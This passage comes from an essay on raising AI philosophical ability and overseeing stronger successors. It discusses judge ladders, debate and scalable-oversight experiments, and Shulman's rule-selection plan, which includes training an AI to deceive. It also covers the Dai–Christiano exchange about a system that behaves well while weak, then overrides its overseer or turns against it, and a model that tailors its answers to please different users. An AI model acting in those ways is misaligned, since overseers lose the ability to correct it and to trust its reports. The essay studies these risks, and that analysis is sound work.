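The successor might do better to argue from what the seed already believes. For instance, it could show that the seed's judgements about pigs and dogs contradict each other, given a principle that the seed accepts. The seed can check the proof of this contradiction itself, so this part of the case requires no trust. The seed must then give up the principle or one of the judgements, and a proof checker can't determine which. The seed should also take into account that the successor chose the example. A poor philosopher probably holds many inconsistent views, and a capable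 successor could select the contradictions that lead the seed towards the successor's preferred conclusion.

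## Can philosophical ability be raised without a prior proof?

Philosophers sometimes train students who surpass them, and nobody proves beforehand that this will happen. AI developers could try to raise a system's philosophical ability in the same way, then look for evidence of success. Some proposals get this evidence from judges slightly weaker than the system, and others from results in other subjects. People have also suggested putting the problem off, either by giving the system a goal whose details it can work out later or by waiting until humans are better philosophers.

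### A ladder of judges

Bentham's Bulldog describes a process in which human philosophers first grade AI systems on the quality of their philosophy, and developers use the grades to train better systems. Once these systems are better at philosophy than the people who graded them, they grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. Judges are supposed to reward skill rather than agreement, so a utilitarian should give high marks to a well-argued defence of Kant. The exception is a conclusion so wrong, such as that the Earth is flat, that the reasoning must contain a serious mistake.

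The ladder works only if judges can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Bentham's Bulldog points out that it is easier to see that Derek Parfit's philosophy is very good than to write at his level. A reader who commented on the essay at Forethought replied that this is not at all obvious in general. Parfit is also a slightly misleading example, because people now read him knowing his reputation, after others have spent decades testing his arguments. Many philosophers now count David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* among the greatest works of philosophy, but it attracted so little notice in 1739 that Hume described it as stillborn.

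Bentham's Bulldog accepts that judges might eventually lose this advantage, but would find it a bit surprising if the pattern abruptly stopped. It could also fade gradually. Suppose, purely for illustration, that we can measure philosophical ability on a scale, and that a judge at level c can recognise good work up to level 30 + 0.6c. If each generation reaches the highest level that its judge can recognise, the ladder goes like this:

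| Judge's level | Highest level it can recognise | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 60 | 66 | 6 |
| 66 | 69.6 | 3.6 |
| 69.6 | 71.8 | 2.2 |
| 75 | 75 | 0 |

After n rounds the level is 75 − 25 × 0.6ⁿ, which approaches 75 but never passes it. If the advantage had stayed at 10 points, the level could have kept rising indefinitely. People who can recognise Parfit's quality know only that they have some advantage at their own level, which is true in both cases.

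Errors can also make the ladder fail before it stalls. If each step has a 95% chance of producing a better philosopher, and the steps fail independently, then all ten of ten steps succeed only about 60% of the time. The 95% is invented too, and the calculation leaves out the chance that a later judge notices an earlier mistake. But a judge that learned from a mistaken judge may well share the mistake.

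Even a very accurate judge can make bad choices when it has many candidates. For example, one of 1,000 systems might be a brilliant philosopher. If the judge always recognises brilliance and mistakes an ordinary philosopher for a brilliant one only 1% of the time, it will pass about 11 systems, and about 10 of them will be ordinary.

In an interview at Forethought, Fin Moorhouse doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. Another worry raised in the interview was that people would select against moral conclusions that seem weird to them and so lock in something mediocre. The exception for absurd conclusions makes this more likely. A judge in 1700 might have thought an argument for letting women vote had gone as badly wrong as an argument for a flat Earth.

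One safeguard is to train several different lines of AIs and trust them only where they converge. They might not converge, because the ideal Kantian may be no worse a philosopher than the ideal utilitarian. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people who know enough biology can see that evolution is true, and that something similar presumably holds for some moral theories. That may be right, but biologists had fossils and breeding experiments to help them agree. Convergence is also weaker evidence when the systems tend to make the same mistakes, as current language models do.

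### How well do AI systems judge arguments?

The second rung of the ladder needs AI systems that can grade philosophy. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of positions in ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind and other subjects. Human experts rated each critique on several scales, including how central its target was to the position, how successfully it attacked that target, and how much of it was correct.

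They rated arguments because they think people agree more easily about an argument than about a conclusion, especially when people can see what the argument responds to. For example, some critics object that utilitarianism breaks down when the happiness to be added up is infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that this objection is nearly irrelevant to someone who has explicitly limited the theory to finite cases.

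One position in the collection claims to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie really does have a moral duty to marry her.

A bad critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks nobody has any moral duties could accept it. A good critique is that the second premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three experts gave the bad critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, and the good one 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, then one of Anthropic's strongest models, gave the bad critique 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness.

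Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much. Showing the model worked examples made it reason more carefully and avoid some of these mistakes. More capable models generally agreed more closely with the human ratings, which is encouraging for the ladder. But letting a model reason at length before answering did not usually help, although it has greatly improved results in mathematics and programming.

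The human ratings have limits too. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, while most of the other raters covered about 200 or fewer, so a high score mainly shows agreement with one careful person. A model could also score well by learning to recognise style rather than quality, because the AI-written critiques in the collection were disproportionately weak and the long ones that the researchers wrote were nearly always strong. Ratings are also slow to collect, since even a short position and critique took 5 to 15 minutes.

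Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, asked 12 models with publicly available weights which of two arguments was better in its logic, its rhetoric and its handling of the other side. They turned these choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each argument a strength, such as a or b, and assumes that

P(the first argument beats the second) = a/(a + b).

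An argument of strength 3 would therefore beat one of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. Some models matched human judgement about equally well but agreed only weakly with each other. Ocampo and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have partial but complementary understanding. If so, a panel of models might do better than any single one.

A judge also has to maintain its position under pressure. In *Ravens and robots*, John Q (2026) describes discussing a puzzle of Carl Hempel's with Deep Research, an OpenAI system. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". A white shoe fits the second statement, so seeing one should apparently make us slightly more confident that all ravens are black. Most philosophers who have written about the puzzle accept this conclusion. John Q offered the counterexample of a world with one raven and one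 shoe, whose colours are independent, so that seeing the shoe gives you no information about the raven's colour.

The system defended the majority view strongly, supplied useful references and forced John Q to refine his argument. It eventually agreed with him, which he regards as usual for such systems. Its agreement is not much evidence that he was right, because the majority has a good reply. Suppose that in the same small world you pick something at random from whatever isn't black, and you get the shoe. This makes it more likely that the raven is black, because if the raven were white, you might have picked it instead. So whether the shoe is evidence depends on how you came to see it. A judge that gives way under pressure could reward whichever system argues longest.

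Some academics already give AI reviewers a role. In Delo's *Strokovna revija*, a co-editor of the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* reports receiving papers written mostly or entirely by language models, and asks why the journal should reject one if the best human and AI reviewers agree that it meets the standard. Bentham's Bulldog estimates that current models are better at philosophy than most undergraduates but somewhat worse than doctoral students and professionals. If that is right, people can still judge the first step in raising AI's philosophical ability themselves.

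### Can a weaker judge supervise a stronger system?

Researchers have tested this mainly on questions with known answers. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, roughly as capable as GPT-2. With their best method, the trained model performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on a range of language tasks. It had not simply copied the weaker model's mistakes, which suggests that a system can learn the intended task from a weaker one whose answers are often wrong.

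Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate by having two strong AI models argue for opposite answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Weaker AI models acting as judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% without one. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program checked that the quotations were real. A debate about whether insects matter morally has no such text to settle what is true.

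Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) modeled the ladder directly, with a trusted system overseeing a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted system for the next step. They measured how oversight depends on ability in four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in code, and estimated how often a whole ladder would succeed. The top system was 400 points above the bottom one on chess's Elo scale, a gap at which the stronger player should score about ten points out of eleven. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and at most 13.5% for each of the other games, and it fell further as the systems grew stronger. These estimates are for particular games and methods, so they don't set an upper limit on what is possible, but they suggest that breaking a large gap into smaller steps isn't enough to make oversight reliable.

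### Choosing a way of reasoning on checkable questions

Carl Shulman's plan avoids the need for a judge of philosophy. He explained it in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and runs a podcast:

1. Write down several sets of rules for good reasoning, and train AIs to follow them.
2. Test each set on questions whose answers people can find out, such as forecasts and scientific problems.
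3. Choose a set that does well, and prefer one that is small and simple.
4. Train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and strengthen the rules until it fails.
5. Apply the rules to questions whose answers nobody can check.

Simple rules are preferable because a long enough set of rules could just list the answers to the test. Developers could enforce the rules with a method Anthropic introduced, in which one model judges whether another has followed instructions written in ordinary language. A rule might require the AI to consider whether it would accept the same argument if the political sides were reversed.

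Shulman's best evidence is that simple rules have greatly improved human reasoning. According to Shulman, only about half the studies in prestigious journals hold up when others repeat them, partly because researchers can choose how to analyse the data after seeing it. Some journals now decide whether to publish a study based on its planned method, before anyone has the results. So far, these studies seem to hold up about as often as their stated error rates imply.

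He would also test the rules on harder questions that people have since answered. One such test would be whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1900 could have anticipated quantum mechanics. This resembles philosophy more than an ordinary forecast does, because the AI would need new concepts. But the developers would have to keep the later answers out of the AI's training, and they would have few independent cases, because there is only one history to test on and its parts are connected. For example, teaching an AI whether there was a recession in 2008 also teaches it something about unemployment and health in the same period.

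Success on checkable questions might still not carry over to philosophy. Suppose two sets of rules differ only in that one gives great weight to moral judgements about particular cases and the other gives them none. They will get the same score on every forecast and theorem, because none of these depends on a moral judgement. The preference for simplicity would then favour the set that ignores moral judgements about cases, which would settle a philosophical dispute without evidence.

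A participant in the discussion of Dai's *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* gives an example of how much can depend on such judgements. Parfit showed that some plausible principles about populations imply that for any population of very happy people, there is a better one consisting of a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Philosophers looked for a way out because the conclusion seemed morally wrong to them, not because it broke a rule of inference. The participant concludes that an AI that reasoned well but did not share human values would have no reason to see a problem.

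Bentham's Bulldog thinks that if Shulman's plan failed, it would be hard to see how anyone could be sure that AIs had found the right answers. A reader at Forethought objected that people can also think about how philosophy differs from subjects where answers can be checked, and adjust the rules accordingly. Bentham's Bulldog agreed to add test cases from philosophy on which people are already confident. The reader wanted more than extra test cases, and suggested asking whether the AI's basic norms of reasoning are plausible in themselves. That is sensible advice for a good philosopher, but a seed with poor judgement would also judge plausibility poorly.

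Another reader argued that philosophy is less separate from observation than the essay assumes. People are confident that a star still exists after it moves beyond the edge of the visible universe, where nobody can observe it, because well-tested physics gives no reason to think anything special happens at that edge. The reader thinks moral progress works the same way. If so, Shulman's plan has a better chance, but philosophical progress may also have to wait for new observations.

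Some moral disputes involve questions people can check. Shulman mentions the old argument that women should be barred from a profession because they did not want to enter it. If women had not wanted to enter it, the bar would have been unnecessary. An AI that only corrected such mistakes could change many people's moral views. Whether pigs feel pain is partly a factual question, but how much their pain matters is harder to test.

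### Leaving the philosophy until later

A seed AI's successor might not need to be good at philosophy at handover. The seed's builders could define the successor's goal as whatever certain people would conclude after ideal reflection, and leave the successor to find out what that is. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, from 2004, is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, as far as their wishes would agree. Paul Christiano's indirect normativity, from 2012, gives the AI the goal of maximising whatever utility function a person would eventually write down in a simulated environment with vast amounts of time and computing power.

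An AI with such a goal is like a trustee whose instructions are in a sealed envelope. The trustee doesn't know the instructions, but has good reason to keep the envelope safe, find a way to open it and avoid wasting the money. A participant in the 2013 discussion argued that an AI would protect the original definition for the same reason, even before it could work out what the definition implied. The builders would then only have to solve decision theory, design a capable goal-seeking system and word the goal.

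The seed then has to prove only that the successor has this goal and pursues it competently, not that the successor is good at philosophy. The goal stays fixed while the successor's beliefs about it change, so Good's theorem gives the successor a reason to learn more before acting.

The definition can still be wrong. According to a Forethought essay about handing decisions to AIs, many philosophical views hold that what is objectively valuable is what we would want if we were ideally reflective. If one of those views is true, a good description of ideal reflection cannot miss what is valuable. If value doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, even ideal reflection might miss it. Either way, somebody has to describe the ideal conditions, and a mistake in that description would affect everything that follows.

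The period before the AI understands its goal is also dangerous. The same participant suggested including a reference to the state of the Earth at a recent date, to give the AI a reason to record that state. Otherwise, it would probably use the Earth for something else before it understood its goal. Recording the state would preserve the information needed for the reflection, but not necessarily the people.

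### Must the system be powerful before it is competent?

Dai's main objection to deferral was that the AI would need superhuman abilities before it could produce any philosophy. To answer as a human overseer would on reflection, it would have to build a detailed model of the overseer, including her philosophical abilities. A person could work out the overseer's answer by asking "What would I think in her place?", but an AI without human philosophical abilities could not. Dai therefore expected a weak version to give answers too poor to show whether the design was safe, while a version strong enough to give good answers might already be out of control.

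Christiano replied that the designs should work with a system of human ability or less. He asked Dai to imagine serving a much more intelligent alien with very different values and philosophical views. Dai could serve it quite well without understanding its philosophy, he argued, by avoiding anything it would find terrible, acquiring resources for it, keeping it safe and leaving it in control.

Dai agreed that this would work at first. But the alien might come to trust you and make you more intelligent than itself. You might then build an increasingly precise model of its values and decide that you could serve it better by acting on the model than by leaving it in control. If the model were subtly wrong, the result could be a disaster, and your good behaviour while you were weaker would have given the alien little warning.

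Christiano answered that a slightly less clever version of you could probably foresee this danger and warn the alien, and that you could also keep asking what it thought of the possible outcomes. He thought the danger came mainly from a large gap in ability between a system and its overseer, which a chain of systems, each a little more capable than the last, would avoid. He acknowledged that the argument fails if a system behaves well in early tests but turns against its overseer once it can. Dai still doubted that any theoretical argument could rule out a catastrophe when so much computing power was involved.

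They also disagreed about how much philosophy a deferential system would need from day to day. Dai noted that acquiring resources constantly raises ethical questions, such as how hard to bargain, which technologies are too dangerous to sell and how much to care about animals. He added that the overseer may not know the answers. Christiano thought that a system pursuing his own values with the options available today would have needed to ask him at most a dozen or so questions to achieve well over 99% of the possible value.

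A system this cautious might fall behind its competitors. Dai thought that explaining an improvement to an overseer and waiting for approval could easily take more resources than inventing the improvement. Christiano suggested fully reviewing only a random sample of projects. If a review takes 100 times the resources of a project but happens only once in 10,000 projects, it adds an average of 1% to the resources each project needs. Dai replied that the system would still have to predict the overseer's decision in every case, because any project might be reviewed.

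Christiano's alien example shows that a system can be good at deferring before it is good at philosophy, so great power need not come first. But a test of the early system measures how well it defers, and Dai is right that this gives little evidence about how well it will do philosophy on its own. Deferral is therefore most useful if the people in charge can still correct the system and eventually make the philosophical progress themselves.

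### Letting people go first

Dai has long preferred to make people smarter before anyone builds a very powerful AI. In 2013 Dai argued that cloning and embryo selection raise ordinary problems of science and engineering, which humans are generally good at solving, and that more money would speed up the work. Dai also argued that mistakes would be less dangerous, because researchers would not have to get everything right the first time. Another participant suggested drugs, brain stimulation and brain-computer interfaces as well. This participant expected at least one approach to succeed within a few decades, but did not know whether the gain in intelligence would be large enough to help.

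Christiano agreed that without time pressure, the safest course would be for people to think about philosophy and strategy without AI or other help, perhaps for a very long time, then adopt one harmless computing aid and repeat the process. He called this "quite an alien scenario" because the real world has time pressure. An embryo selected today would need about 25 years to become a trained philosopher, so relying on embryo selection would require AI development to stop or slow down for decades.

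In recent forum comments, Dai still favours pausing AI development and enhancing human intelligence. One objector thought a pause would be far more useful later, plausibly by a factor of ten, when AIs could help with the problems it was meant to give people time to solve. Dai answered that there could be more than one pause. An early one would set a precedent and give people time to make later AIs better at philosophy. Without an early pause, AIs might speed up every field except those where people most need help.

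Enhanced humans would also be successors of a kind, and nobody could prove in advance that they would be better philosophers. But people have much more experience with this change than with a new AI design, because human intelligence already varies widely. A slightly smarter person would still share most of our instincts and intuitions, and so may also share our mistakes.

Time and intelligence may not be enough either. Dai observes that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and thinks most lack both the raw ability and the philosophical tradition they need to reflect well on their values. People also use moral views to compete for status, which few will admit because admitting it would lower their status. Dai thinks the solution requires a breakthrough in metaphilosophy that is convincing enough that everyone eventually agrees on the right way to deliberate.

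### Will AI philosophy lag behind?

Dai expects AIs to be worse at philosophy than at other subjects by default, because training them requires either enormous amounts of data or feedback that is fast and easy to get, and philosophy has neither. The post *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares this with image generators that could draw convincing faces but often gave people six fingers. Newer generators draw hands much better, but this is only partly reassuring about philosophy, because bad arguments are harder to spot than extra fingers and can persuade intelligent people for centuries.

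AIs could even slow philosophy down. Dai worries that they will improve at inventing plausible arguments, or at persuading people that their own bad ideas are good, faster than they improve at finding the truth. Arguments also multiply quickly. If every argument has three possible replies, the tenth round contains 59,049 replies and the twentieth about 3.5 billion. AIs could write out far more of these than people could read, but somebody would still have to decide which lines of argument to follow. Philosophers who have read the same literature often reach different conclusions, so a more complete set of arguments might not produce agreement, and many people would then be tempted to let the AIs decide.

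Bentham's Bulldog gives several reasons for optimism. Philosophers don't have to wait for laboratory results, so AIs could make progress quickly once they were good enough. Dai has also come to think it plausible that AIs could speed up philosophy more than science for this reason. Bentham's Bulldog adds that developers, unlike evolution, can aim for philosophical ability directly, and that future AIs could do an enormous amount of work on designing better training methods. He thinks AIs will probably be closer to the right answers than humans even if they don't reach them.

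Dai can point out that, in the evidence from Cooper and colleagues, extra reasoning usually failed to improve the models' judgement of arguments. The optimists can reply that more capable models were better judges, even though probably no one had designed them for this task. So ability does seem to carry over from other subjects to some extent, but the results don't show whether philosophical ability will improve as fast as ability in those subjects.

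Whom we compare the AIs with also matters. Someone who replied to Dai thought that today's Claude has better philosophical reasoning and starting values than the US president, Elon Musk or the general public, and that these are the people who would otherwise decide. On this view, waiting for AIs to match the best human philosophers sets too high a standard. Dai replied that AIs could give very different answers to different people, and asked whether anyone knew what answers Musk gets about philosophy from Grok, his company's model. Developers could test for this, without knowing which answer is right, by asking a model the same question while posing as users with different opinions. If the answers change to suit the user, the model is not a reliable adviser.
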